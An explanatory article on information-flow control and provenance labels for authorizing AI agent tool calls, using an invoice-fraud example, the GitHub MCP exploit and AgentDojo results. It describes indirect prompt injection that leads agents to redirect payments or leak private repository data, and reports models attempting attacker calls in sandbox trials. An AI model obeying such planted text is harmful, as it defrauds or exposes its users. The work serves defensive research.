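# Provenance and taint labels on tool-call arguments in AI agent authorization

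## What a tool-call authorization check sees and what it misses

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by calling tools, functions that read a mailbox, query a database or pay a bill. An authorization check can allow or block a call before it runs. The usual check uses the caller's identity, the tool name and the arguments, but has no information about where the argument values came from.

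A provenance label is metadata attached to a value that summarizes the record of its sources, in the simplest case as "trusted" or "untrusted". When untrusted data contributes to a value, the value also gets the untrusted label, which security engineers call taint. An authorization check that reads these labels could allow a payment to an account the user named, but hold the same payment if the account number came from a stranger's email.

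### The agent loop and the policy decision point

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop that most agents follow. The program around the model sends it the conversation so far and a description of each tool and its parameters. The model returns either text for the user or a request to call a tool, which contains the tool's name and the arguments that the model chose. The request is only structured text, so nothing happens until the program parses it and runs the tool. The program then appends the result to the conversation and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model returns a final answer instead of a request.

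The program therefore decides whether to run a requested call, and it can consult a policy decision point before execution. This component evaluates the proposed call and returns allow, deny or ask a human. The *Authorization API 1.0* specification from the OpenID Foundation, a digital identity standards body, distinguishes it from the policy enforcement point, which queries it and normally enforces its decision. In an agent, the enforcement point is often a gateway in front of the tools. If every call goes through the gateway, a manipulated model cannot get a denied call executed.

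The draft standard *AuthZen Profile for Model Context Protocol Tool Authorization* (Tulshibagwale and Olivier, 2026) shows what an authorization request usually contains. It covers tools that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface between agents and tool servers. The enforcement point fills in the request's four parts (subject, action, resource and context) from the parameters of the call and the claims in the caller's access token. In the draft's example, the subject is alice@example.com, the action is `get_customer`, the resource is customer cust-12345, and the context holds the agent's identifier and a case number. The draft defines no field for the origin of an argument. By July 2026, the same two editors had split the work into a general framework and an MCP binding, both still drafts (*Getting Cozy with COAZ*, 2026).

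Commercial products work much the same way. Amazon Web Services (AWS) made its version generally available on 3 March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). AWS's *Policy Overview* gives the example of a 450-dollar refund. The gateway takes the principal (the identity on whose authority the call is made) from the login token, the action from the tool's name, and the context from the arguments, here an order number and an amount. One rule permits the user "refund-agent" to make refunds below 500 dollars, so the call is allowed. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, a policy's context is limited to the tool's input parameters, so someone writing a policy who wanted to add "only if the order number came from the customer" would have no field to refer to.

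### Two payments that look alike

For example, a clerk might ask an accounts-payable agent to pay the latest invoice from a supplier, Norden Paper, for 8,200 euros. The agent can search the mailbox, open attachments, look up suppliers in the company's records and call `send_payment` with a payee, an account number, an amount and a reference. Norden Paper has just changed banks, so the account number on file is out of date. In one case, the clerk has phoned the supplier and types the new number into the request. In another, the clerk types no number, and the agent takes one from a PDF attached to an email that a fraudster sent in the supplier's name.

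| | The clerk typed the number | The number came from the attachment |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | The clerk, through the agent | The clerk, through the agent |
| Tool | `send_payment` | `send_payment` |
| Payee and amount | Norden Paper, 8,200 euros | Norden Paper, 8,200 euros |
| Account number | Valid format, not on file | Valid format, not on file |
| Source of the account number | The clerk | An email from outside |

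The policy decision point receives the first four rows. The two account numbers differ, but the digits don't show which one is the fraudster's. A limit on the amount, like the one in the refund example, either allows both payments or blocks both.

Checking the account number against a list of approved accounts is an obvious partial fix. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, audited three toolkits for building agents: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three control which tools an agent may use, but by default none checks the concrete argument values against a policy before the call runs. In a demonstration with a mocked payment system, a scripted model output contained a call to redirect a merchant's payouts to `acct_ATTACKER_999`, and LangChain's normal dispatch executed it. ScopeGate, the check that Mellafe Zuvic built, blocked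 the identical call because the account was not in the operator's predefined set.

Such a list would block both the fraudster's number and the one the clerk typed, since neither is on file. Somebody would then have to add the new account, and attackers could target whatever that person or program relies on. ScopeGate's deployment rule in effect reflects this risk by forbidding policy entries that come, directly or indirectly, from a model's output, which applies a provenance condition to the list instead of the payment. Lists also suit some arguments better than others. A company can list its suppliers' accounts, but it could hardly list every address an assistant might reasonably email.

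### Indirect prompt injection and the confused deputy

The fraudster's PDF can mislead the agent in two ways. First, it may contain an instruction, for example that all open invoices now go to a new account and the agent should update the records before paying. This is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker tries to steer an agent's actions by planting instructions in data it will read. It works because language models operate directly on text and, as Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *AgentDojo*, lack a formal way to distinguish instructions from data.

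The PDF may also contain no instructions, only a false number in the box marked "bank details". The agent then does what the clerk asked but with the wrong number, and a filter that searches for suspicious instructions finds nothing. A label that records where the number came from covers both cases, which is a large part of its appeal for payments.

Better models reduce the danger but don't remove it. Mellafe Zuvic reports a test of 27 models in which cheaper models attempted the attacker's call in an average of 60 percent of trials when the injected text presented the call as a necessary step of the user's task. The average for flagship models was 19 percent, but results varied widely, and one model never attempted the call. In a separate replica of a payment assistant, with text modelled on business email fraud, two of the cheaper models attempted the unauthorized payout in all ten trials.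 These figures count attempts in a sandbox, not completed thefts, but an attempt can succeed if nothing checks the argument values after the model produces them.

Security engineers knew this kind of failure long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler kept usage statistics in its own directory, so the engineers had given it permission to write there. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

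Hardy argues that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, its own licence and the user who had started it, and had no way to specify which authority to use for which file. The engineers added exceptions to the rule for opening files until it needed fourteen boolean operators. In the invoice case, the agent is the deputy. It holds the clerk's authority to pay and takes the payee from the attachment. The agent's position is worse than the compiler's because the compiler's source code kept the user's file name and the statistics file separate, while the model receives the clerk's words and the fraudster's in one stretch of text.

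### The GitHub case of 2025

*GitHub MCP Exploited*, published by the security company Invariant Labs in May 2025, demonstrates the problem on the code-hosting site GitHub. A user has a public repository and some private ones, and has connected an agent to GitHub. An attacker plants instructions in an issue, a kind of bug report that anyone can file, in the public repository. When the user asks the agent to look through the open issues, the agent reads the planted one, fetches data from the private repositories and writes it into a public pull request (a proposed code change).

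The user was allowed to read the private repositories and write to the public one, so checking each call separately would have found nothing wrong. Invariant Labs therefore attributed the flaw to the agent's architecture, not GitHub's server code. In August, GitHub (2025) responded with a scanner that looks for secrets, such as access tokens, in tool calls on public repositories. This closes one route for stolen credentials, but the demonstration had also leaked the user's salary and a plan to move to South America, neither of which is a credential.

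### Labels, their order and the join

Information-flow control addresses both the payment and the leak. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* divides it into three steps: label every piece of data that enters the agent, carry the labels over to whatever the agent derives from it, and check them before each tool call. In the GitHub case, the issue is labeled "untrusted" and the private code "secret". A policy then bars an agent from posting in public once it has read both. An agent that has worked only on public repositories, or only on private ones, can finish without interruption.

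The two kinds of label are integrity labels, which record how far a value's sources deserve trust, and confidentiality labels, which record who may read the value. Both are ordered by restrictiveness. The notation a ⊑ b means that b is at least as restrictive as a, so data may flow from a to b. Thus public ⊑ secret, and trusted ⊑ untrusted. Untrusted ranks above trusted because a trusted value may go anywhere an untrusted one may, and also to some places an untrusted one may not, such as the account field of a payment.

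When the agent combines several inputs, the label of the result is their join, written a ⊔ b. It is the lowest label that lies at or above both:

- a ⊑ a ⊔ b and b ⊑ a ⊔ b, so the result keeps every restriction of its inputs;
- if a ⊑ c and b ⊑ c, then a ⊔ b ⊑ c, so the result gains no restriction beyond those.

Hence trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted. The join of two label pairs combines each part separately, and the result can be stricter than either input. For example, (trusted, secret) ⊔ (untrusted, public) = (untrusted, secret). In the GitHub case, the private code was trusted and secret, the issue was untrusted and public, and the danger came from having both in one context.

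Labels can be finer than two levels. A confidentiality label may list the permitted readers, and then the join is the intersection of the lists. Microsoft's example is a user, Alex, who asks an agent to deal with unanswered email. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales. Marco has written to ask about the sales, but has no right to see them yet. Once the agent has read both messages, anything it writes carries the label

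{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

and the policy stops it from replying to Marco on its own. Had Priya copied Marco in on the preview, the calculation would be {Alex, Priya, Marco} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex, Marco}, and the reply could go out. No attacker figures in this example. The labels catch an honest mistake by the same rule that catches a theft.

An integrity label may in the same way list everyone who could have written a value, and here, as Costa and colleagues explain, the join is the union. Suppose the agent drafts a payment from the clerk's request and the emailed attachment. The possible writers are

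{clerk} ∪ {anyone who can email the company} = {clerk, anyone who can email the company}

A policy for the account field can require every possible writer to have the company's permission to set bank details, and this draft fails that requirement. The rules for readers and writers are opposite because a reader of combined data needs permission for every part of it, while a single dishonest writer can corrupt the whole.

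Joining labels is easy, but deciding which ones to join is harder when a language model combines the inputs. Anything in the model's context may have affected its output, so the basic design that Costa and colleagues describe labels each proposed call with the join of the labels on everything the model has read. This means even the account number that the clerk typed becomes untrusted once the agent has opened the attachment. Much of the later work, including the same group's FIDES system, tries to avoid this loss.

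The mathematics behind these labels dates from the 1970s. Dorothy Denning's 1976 model arranged security classes in a lattice and used the join to classify results computed from several inputs. Kenneth Biba's integrity model reversed the secrecy rules to protect trusted data from corruption by untrusted data. Perl's taint mode brought the idea into everyday programming. The interpreter marks input from outside the program as tainted and refuses to use it in risky operations, such as running a shell command, until the programmer has extracted the value with a pattern match. TaintDroid, published in 2010, tracked private data such as a phone's location through Android apps. Costa and colleagues cite it as a precedent for deliberately limiting their own guarantee to the direct flow of data, which excludes what an observer could infer from the agent's choice of actions.

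The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cautions that the record of an agent's run may show that a source influenced a decision without showing that the source justified it. Similarly, a trusted label doesn't establish that a value is correct. If the clerk misheard the supplier on the phone, the wrong number would still count as trusted.

### Capabilities and separation of duty

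Hardy instead proposed using capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that each grant authority for a specific action. Rather than typing a file name, the user would hand the compiler a capability for the output file, which identifies the file and authorizes writing to it. The user who wiped the billing records would have had no capability for that file. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) proposes a version for agents, a signed record that contains the agent's identity, the authority granting the permission, the target resource and the limits on its use.

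A capability defines what a caller may do, whereas a label records a value's sources or permitted readers. A token for paying Norden Paper up to 10,000 euros would allow both payments in the table above. The token could also fix the account number, but then its issuer must already have the right number from a trustworthy source. The two mechanisms work well together, and *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) issues tokens only after checking the source of arguments such as the payee. Some papers instead use "capability" for metadata on a value, and the "capability gates" in Mellafe Zuvic's title are lists of the tools that an agent may call.

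Separation of duty, a long-standing defence against payment fraud, is the rule that no one party may perform two steps that together would allow fraud or error to pass. In accounts payable, the employee who edits a supplier's bank details should not also release payments to that supplier. A system can enforce the rule by comparing identities, which a policy decision point receives. Suppose the clerk's agent proposes the payment to Norden Paper and a manager approves it. The system allows the payment because the clerk and the manager are different people. But if the manager checked the account number only against the same PDF, one outsider supplied both the number and its confirmation.

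### AgentDojo

Most published measurements of these defences come from AgentDojo, the benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024. It simulates four settings with working tools and invented data: the messaging service Slack, a travel agency, a bank, and an office workspace with email, calendar and files. Each setting has a list of user tasks and a list of attacker goals, and each pairing of a task with a goal is one security case. The first version had 629 cases. *SecOPD* (2026) gives the breakdown of a later version with 949.

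| Setting | User tasks | Attacker goals, 2024 | Cases, 2024 | Cases, later version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 6 | 240 | 560 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 | 949 |

All the new cases are in the workspace setting. *AgentDojo Inspect*, a US government version, added attacks there that try to steal data in bulk. The main benchmark now includes them, so results from before and after the change are not strictly comparable. More than half of the current cases concern office work.

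The benchmark has two main measures. Attack success rate is the share of security cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. Utility is the share of the user's tasks that the agent completes, measured with and without an attack. Ordinary code computes both from the final state of the simulated world, such as which transfers the bank has made. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as judge because an injection that fooled the agent might also fool the judge. In their tests, 2024 models completed fewer than 66 percent of the tasks even without an attack, and attacks succeeded against the best agents in fewer than 25 percent of cases.

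One banking task resembles the invoice example. The user asks the agent to pay the bill in the file "bill-december-2023.txt" and gives no other details, so the agent has to read the payee from the file. A policy that accepts only payees named by the user would block this legitimate request, and the benchmark would record the block as lost utility.

Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, found faults in the scoring. Some injections overwrite text that the task depends on, such as the items and amounts in a bill, so even an agent that resists the attack can't finish the task. Some checks are so rigid that they fail an agent for sending an extra message along with the right one. After the scoring was fixed, an undefended GPT-4o's utility under attack rose from 61 to 72 percent.

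Bhagwatkar and colleagues' more serious complaint is that the stock attacks are weak. A simple filter, a language model that rewrites each tool result to remove suspected injections, reduced attack success on AgentDojo to zero. They then attacked their own filter on the Slack tasks with disguised injections and an attacker model that revised its text after each failure, and 30 percent of the attacks succeeded. A filter's zero on the stock attacks therefore doesn't show that it would stop other attacks. A label policy's zero is stronger evidence if the policy blocks the harmful call whatever the injected text says, which requires that the labels are correct and the policy covers the call.

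## Labelling data as it enters the agent

Every label that a policy reads is a join of labels assigned earlier, so a mistake in the first one carries through to the decision. Costa and colleagues treat the user's request and the developer's standing instructions as trusted and public. Everything else reaches the agent through tools, and in their formal model a tool's result gets the label

label(data the tool read) ⊔ label(call) ⊔ label(arguments)

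The data's label comes from a judgement about its source. The other two terms are there because an attacker can influence a result without writing any of it. Suppose the agent takes a supplier's name from the fraudster's email and looks it up in the company's records. The company's staff wrote the record, but the fraudster chose which one the agent got, perhaps that of a real supplier the fraudster controls. The result is therefore untrusted, but it would be trusted if the clerk had typed the name. *SPA* (2026), a design for agents that keep working across many requests, has much the same rule, with a fixed output label for each tool.

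### One label per result, per field or per node

The simplest choice is one label for the whole result, as in GitHub's MCP server. According to the documentation of its labelling code, pkg.go.dev's *ifc*, this is because a result reaches the agent as one block, and once its items are together in the context, the agent can copy them anywhere together. If a search covers ten repositories and one is private, the whole result is labelled private. Separate labels could lead a client to release a "public" item that had arrived alongside private data.

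This argument assumes that the client puts the whole result into the model's context. But FIDES can withhold the untrusted parts, so it benefits from finer labels. A structured result is a tree, such as a list of emails that each have a sender, a subject and a body. Costa and colleagues' model allows a label on any node of the tree, and that label covers everything below it. In their AgentDojo tests, they labelled only one level deep, so a dictionary nested inside another got a single label. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists the choice of granularity as an open problem, because a language model reads its context as one stream of tokens that may mix several sources.

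In the invoice example, a label for each field could look like this. The vendor-master record is the company's own entry for the supplier.

| Value | Who could have written it | Integrity label |
|---|---|---|
| Amount in the clerk's request | The clerk | Trusted |
| Sender address of the email | Anyone, unless the mail server authenticates it | Untrusted by default |
| Time of arrival | The company's mail server | Trusted |
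| Subject and body | The sender | Untrusted |
| Amount in the PDF | Whoever made the PDF | Untrusted |
| Account number in the PDF | Whoever made the PDF | Untrusted |
| Account number in the vendor-master record | Staff who may edit supplier data | Trusted |
| Notes in the vendor-master record | Staff, who may paste in suppliers' emails | Untrusted |

The 8,200 euro amount appears twice, and its label depends on where the agent got it. Finer labels gain nothing inside the PDF, because one stranger wrote both the amount and the account number. They help most with the vendor-master record, where a single label would either taint a good account number or mark as trusted whatever text somebody pasted into the notes.

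### Tools, access lists and senders

Some tools can have a fixed label. Costa and colleagues give the examples of a web search, whose results are public and untrusted, and a search of a corporate database, whose results are confidential and trusted. A fixed label doesn't work for a mailbox tool, because the same tool returns mail from the finance director and from strangers.

For confidentiality, the labelling code can often use an existing access list. Costa and colleagues treated an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers. They acknowledge that people may have shared the message more widely, so this label may be stricter than necessary. GitHub's server attaches only the word "private", and the client looks up who can read the repository when the agent is about to send data out.

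Write permissions can supply integrity labels in a similar way. GitHub (2025) uses them in its server's lockdown mode to filter content by author, without attaching labels. If an agent requests an issue in a public repository and the issue's author lacks push access (permission to change the code), the server returns an error. It also drops comments by such authors from the results.

Nobody needs permission to send an email, so a rule for email has to depend on the sender. Costa and colleagues mention DMARC, a standard that lets mail servers check whether a message really comes from the domain in its sender address. A successful check narrows the possible writers on the label from "anyone who can email the company" to "anyone who can send from this domain". That stops a fraudster who forges Norden Paper's address, but not one who registers a similar-looking domain or has stolen the password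 to a real Norden Paper mailbox. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* concludes that authentication establishes where data came from, not whether it is safe or correct, and so should not confer trust automatically.

### GitHub's rule for public and private repositories

Microsoft, which worked with GitHub on the server's labels, summarizes the rule as follows: files and issues from public repositories are public and untrusted, and those from private repositories are private and trusted. The code's documentation agrees about files but not about issues, which it treats as untrusted everywhere because attackers can control their text. pkg.go.dev's *ifc* (2026), the version published on 18 May, already had this stricter rule. The current rules also cover many other kinds of result, including these:

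| Result | Integrity | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|
| Files and commits | Trusted only in private repositories | Follows the repository |
| Issues | Untrusted | Follows the repository |
| Releases | Trusted | Public only if the repository is public and no release is a draft |
| List of collaborators | Trusted | Private |
| Logs of automated workflows | Untrusted | Follows the repository |
| Security alerts | Untrusted | Private |

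According to the documentation, files in private repositories are trusted because only collaborators can land changes there. This assumes that every collaborator is honest and still controls their own account. An outside contractor with push access is trusted as much as the project's founder. The rule also assumes that collaborators don't bring in text from elsewhere. But a developer might copy in a third-party library whose readme contains planted instructions, and the agent would then treat those instructions as trusted.

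Such a mistake can also weaken confidentiality. Microsoft's sample policy for posting to a Teams channel allows a message if the context is trusted, even if some members of the channel are not permitted to read its contents. The policy assumes that such a release is suspicious only when an attacker's text is in the context. If that text is labelled as trusted, the policy allows the leak.

GitHub's own research group, GitHub Next, rates the same material differently from the MCP server. *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes its scale for automated workflows, which runs from "merged" at the top through "approved", "unapproved" and "none" to "blocked". A commit on the default branch of a public repository is rated "merged" because a maintainer accepted it, but the MCP server labels it untrusted. Issues in private repositories are "approved" on the scale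 and untrusted on the server. The server's labels depend on who could have written a text, while GitHub Next also considers whether it was reviewed. Both approaches are defensible, but an organization that uses both products should know that "trusted" means something different in each.

### Labels taken from the list of attacks

AgentDojo has no labels, so Costa and colleagues had to add their own to test FIDES. They considered trusting authenticated senders and system timestamps, but chose a simpler rule to get a clear baseline. A field is untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack targets it. If one attack uses the body of one email, the bodies of all emails are untrusted.

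With this rule, the labels can't miss a field that the test attacks use. No attack succeeded against FIDES, which shows that its label tracking and policies work when the labels are right. The result doesn't measure how often a company would overlook a dangerous field, since a company doesn't know in advance which attacks it will face.

The rule also affects utility in both directions. It is too strict about colleagues' emails because it treats their text as untrusted, just like a stranger's. In one office task, the agent was asked for a password-reset link from the mailbox and failed to return the right one because it could not tell trusted senders from untrusted ones.

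On the other hand, the rule trusts any field that no attack targets. In the banking tasks, the amounts and dates of transactions are trusted, while their subject lines are untrusted. One task asks the agent to change the user's password if it finds a suspicious transaction. The agent judged a large amount suspicious and changed the password without opening the subject line, and the policy allowed this. But whoever makes a payment chooses its amount, so an outsider could influence the decision, though only crudely. If AgentDojo added an attack that used amounts, amounts would become untrusted and the policy would block this task.

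### Defaults from MCP tool annotations

Writing rules by hand for hundreds of tools is slow, and the Model Context Protocol offers a shortcut. A server can annotate each tool with hints about its behaviour. Model Context Protocol (2026), a post by the protocol's maintainers, gives their meanings and the values a client should assume when a hint is missing. Three of them bear on labels and policies:

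| Hint | Meaning if true | If missing |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool doesn't modify its environment | False |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something, not just add to it | True |
| `openWorldHint` | It deals with external entities | True |

Microsoft proposes to infer labels from these hints. A client would assume that all of a call's arguments flow into the result, and would label results from open-world tools untrusted and results from tools that require a login private. The hints could also replace handwritten policies. The client would always allow read-only tools that are closed-world, allow those that are open-world if all arguments are public, and ask the user about destructive tools.

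An honest mistake in a hint can defeat this labelling. A developer might set `openWorldHint` to false on a `search_mailbox` tool because the mailbox is an internal company system. But strangers wrote much of the mail, and with the hint set to false, the fraudster's PDF would not be labelled untrusted. The protocol's maintainers concede that "external" could mean outside the company network or outside the local machine, depending on where the server runs. They advise treating anything a tool considers external as a possible source of untrusted content. The hint also applies to the whole tool, so it can't distinguish a colleague's email from a stranger's. A working group is discussing whether to allow annotations on individual results.

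A dishonest server could do more damage by declaring a tool read-only and then deleting files, which is why the specification tells clients not to rely on annotations unless they trust the server. Under Microsoft's rules, a tool that falsely claimed to be read-only and closed-world would also receive any secret the agent passed to it as an argument. Inference from hints is therefore suitable only for servers the organization already trusts.

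Missing hints are safer, since the defaults assume the worst, but they are very common. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) collected the annotations of 98,291 tools on remote servers. One publisher supplied 45 percent of the tools and set all the hints on every one. Of the rest, 47.2 percent had no hints. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) sampled 400 locally installed servers at random and got 195 to start. Those 195 servers had 2,766 tools, of which 58.8 percent had no hints, compared with 41.5 percent in a hand-picked set of well-known servers. A client that applied the defaults strictly would ask the user about every call to a tool without hints.

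Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, estimated the effect of such caution. They paired 269 destructive tools with 25 open-source applications that can call them. Under default settings, the tool would run without enforced human approval in 60.7 percent of pairs. If every application asked for approval unless a tool's hints marked it as safe, the figure would fall to 5.4 percent. The remaining pairs involve tools that can delete data, send messages or spend money but whose hints mark them as read-only or non-destructive. The 5.4 percent covers only tools that an automatic search had flagged as possibly destructive. With the tools it missed included, the figure would be at least 10.6 percent across a wider set of 41 applications and developer kits.

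The drawback is that, for flagged tools that turned out not to be destructive, the share of pairs in which the application asks the user would rise from 32.5 to 82.6 percent. None of these studies compares `openWorldHint` with the actual source of a tool's data, so the error rate that matters most for integrity labels remains unknown.

### Labelling effort and automatic labelling

Writing labels by hand takes work for every tool. To add a server to Microsoft's experimental gateway, a developer must describe the structure of each tool's results, write a Python function that computes their labels, and write or choose a policy. GitHub's labelling code had four such functions in its May 2026 version and has 17 in the current one. Many depend on details that only someone familiar with GitHub would know. For example, draft releases stay hidden even in a public repository.

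*APPA* (2026) lets developers annotate tools gradually. It makes conservative assumptions about anything unlabelled, so any call it allows with partial labels would also pass with complete ones. Incomplete labelling therefore reduces utility but not security, provided that the existing labels are correct.

Some designs rely on the user to decide which tools or agents deserve trust. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveys eight papers on trust labels and considers it a strong assumption that end users can make this decision. The clerk in the invoice example may know a lot about suppliers but nothing about what a mailbox tool returns.

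Language models can do part of the labelling. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) compared the labels that OpenAI's o1 and human annotators gave to the tools in InjecAgent, another prompt-injection benchmark. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.95 overall and 0.92 for integrity. In one disagreement, o1 rated the sensitivity of a browser tool that could lead a user to a phishing page as low, while the human annotators rated it as moderate. The paper still recommends that a person review the model's labels.

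*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) found weaker agreement on 120 tools, which included deliberately ambiguous and high-stakes cases. Three people labelled each tool from its name, description and inputs. A language model matched their consensus on 95.8 percent of labels for the tool's main action, but on only 85.7 percent for data sensitivity and 86.6 percent for externality, the properties closest to confidentiality and outside contact.

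*AgentArmor* (2025) automates more of the work by deriving labels for a tool's parameters and return values from the tool's description. But the server's author writes that description, so a careless or dishonest author can mislead this method, as they can with annotations. Yao and colleagues had models read the source code instead. Human annotators agreed with the models about destructiveness on 51 of the 56 tools they felt sure about, and in every disagreement the models were too cautious. Reading the code seems better where it is available. But even a correct label for the mailbox tool would be the same for Norden Paper's real invoice and a forged one.

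### When the trusted source is wrong

Suppose the fraudster emails the "new" bank details in January, and an employee believes the message and enters them in the vendor-master record. In March, the clerk asks the agent to pay Norden Paper, and the agent takes the account number from that record. The clerk's request and the record are both labelled trusted, so the join of their labels is trusted and the policy allows the payment.

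Wang, Li and Tian (2026) call this same-observation pollution in *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* and list it as a limitation of their defence, AuthGraph. AuthGraph checks whether an argument came from the tool that the task calls for, so a flight code must come from the flight search. If an attacker tampers with the flight-search system, the false code still comes from the flight search, so it passes. GitHub Next acknowledges a similar problem with maintainers' accounts. If an attacker takes one over, everything the attacker posts from it still counts as approved.

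Later steps can't repair the error because they have no information beyond the label. A join preserves the restrictions on its inputs but can't add a missing one. Catching the fraud takes information from outside the label system, such as confirmation from the supplier by phone.

The agent can also corrupt the source. The instruction planted in the PDF was to update the supplier's records before paying. In Costa and colleagues' formal model, a value that a tool writes to storage keeps its label, so the new number would still be untrusted when the agent read it back. An ordinary supplier database stores the number without its label. If the labelling rule trusts every vendor-master record, the agent will then read the fraudster's number back as trusted. The tool that edits supplier records therefore needs as much protection as the tool that sends payments.

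The person who writes the rules can cause the same failure without any attack on the source, for example by trusting the whole mailbox because the company runs the mail server. Such mistakes are hard to notice, whereas a label that is too strict blocks legitimate work and somebody complains. GitHub Next logs every item its filter removes, so maintainers can find and relax overly strict rules, but the log has no entry for an item that wrongly passed as trusted.

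## How labels pass through a language model

A taint tracker can follow data through an ordinary program because the code specifies every operation. After the line `total = price + tax`, the label of `total` is the join of the labels of `price` and `tax`, and no other variable matters. No such code shows how a language model produces its output, and any word in the context may have changed any word of that output. If the agent proposes a payment to the account number in the PDF, the matching digits are easy to see, but the PDF may also have affected the choice of payee or the decision to pay at all. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) calls calculating labels through a language model an open challenge.

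*Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves how much a model's internals can reveal about which inputs affect its output. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, information moves between positions in the text only through attention, a set of weights that determine how much each position draws on earlier ones. If no later position attends to an input, small changes to that input can't affect the output. In practice, this rarely rules out any input, because the output attends to every input at least a little. A tiny weight doesn't prove that an input is irrelevant either. In one of the paper's constructions, an input gets a weight of about two billionths, but a different value in the same place would attract far more attention and flip the output.

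### The context label

In the basic design that Costa and colleagues describe, each proposed call inherits the labels of everything the model has read. Two algorithms implement it. Algorithm 5 is a basic planner that keeps the conversation history, together with a single label for all of it, the context label. Algorithm 4 is the loop around the planner, which queries the model, checks the policy and runs the tools. Together they work as follows:

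1. When a message arrives from the user, the model or a tool, the planner adds it to the history. The new context label is the join of the old one and the message's label.
2. The loop sends the history and the list of tools to the model. The model's reply gets the join of their labels. The tool list is trusted and public, so the reply's label equals the context label.
3. If the reply is a tool call, the tool name and every argument inherit the reply's label.
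4. The loop checks the labelled call against the policy and stops if the call violates it.
5. Otherwise, the loop runs the tool and labels the result with the join already described, of the call, its arguments and the data read. Any stored data that the tool may have changed gets the same label.
6. The result goes back to the planner as a new message.

The context label can therefore only become more restrictive as the conversation goes on. LIO, an older security library that keeps a running label for a computation, has the same property. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) builds on LIO. After the program fetches a page from phony.com, the running label includes that site.

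The policy for consequential actions (calls with effects that matter outside the agent) requires the join of the labels on the tool name and all the arguments to be trusted. Since the basic planner gives them all the same label, the policy in effect allows these actions only if the model has read nothing untrusted so far.

### Label creep in the invoice example

In the honest version of the payment to Norden Paper, the clerk types the payee, the amount and the new account number into the request. `send_payment` also needs a reference, which the agent has to find on the invoice. In this example, the supplier lookup returns only fields that the company's staff maintain.

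| Step | Label of the call | Label of the result | Context label afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clerk makes the request | None | None | (trusted, public) |
| Look up Norden Paper | (trusted, public) | (trusted, secret) | (trusted, secret) |
| Search the mailbox | (trusted, secret) | (untrusted, secret) | (untrusted, secret) |
| Open the PDF | (untrusted, secret) | (untrusted, secret) | (untrusted, secret) |
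| Call `send_payment` | (untrusted, secret) | None, the policy blocks the call | (untrusted, secret) |

Three of the four arguments came from the clerk, but all four carry the untrusted label. A payment to the fraudster's account would have the same labels. The policy stops the fraud, but the labels don't help it distinguish the fraudulent payment from the legitimate one.

The order of the steps matters too. If the agent had looked up the supplier after opening the PDF, even the company's own record would have been labeled untrusted. The policy also blocks a payment to another supplier if the clerk requests one later in the same conversation. Security researchers call this spread of restrictive labels label creep. In Costa and colleagues' banking tests with GPT-4o, the basic planner completed 98.8 percent of tasks without the policy and 37.5 percent with it.

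Dividing the work among several agents can slow the spread, since an agent that never receives the PDF keeps a clean context. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, measured the effect in a simulation without a language model. They generated random tasks of 20 tool calls, divided the calls among five agents, marked some calls as sources of secret data, and measured the share of calls that introduced a secret label or ran under one. Their baseline directly linked only the agents that needed each other's results. With four secret sources, the share was about 5 percentage points higher than the baseline in a star layout, where a coordinator relays the messages, and about 3 points higher in a ring.

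Using more agents also helped, as did giving the sensitive tools to only a few of them. But labels kept spreading even in the baseline, because a task that needs secret data has to pass it on. Gregory and colleagues conclude that even a well-designed system needs a way to remove labels from data. They count every call under a secret label as a loss, although a real policy would allow many of these calls, so their figures measure how much labels spread rather than how many tasks fail.

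### Keeping only the influential inputs

If the model didn't need the PDF to produce its output, the PDF's label is an unnecessary restriction. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, turn this idea into a test. With only two labels, trusted and untrusted, it has three steps:

1. Run the model on all the documents and record its output.
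2. Remove the untrusted documents and calculate how probable the same output would be without them.
3. If the output is almost as probable as before, run the model again on the trusted documents alone. Return the new output and label it trusted. Otherwise, keep the untrusted label.

The calculation uses perplexity, a standard measure of how improbable a text is under a model. For an output of n tokens (words or pieces of words) to which the model assigns probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the score is the negative of the perplexity:

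U = −(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A less restrictive label L′ passes the test if

U(all documents) − U(documents labelled at or below L′) ≤ λ

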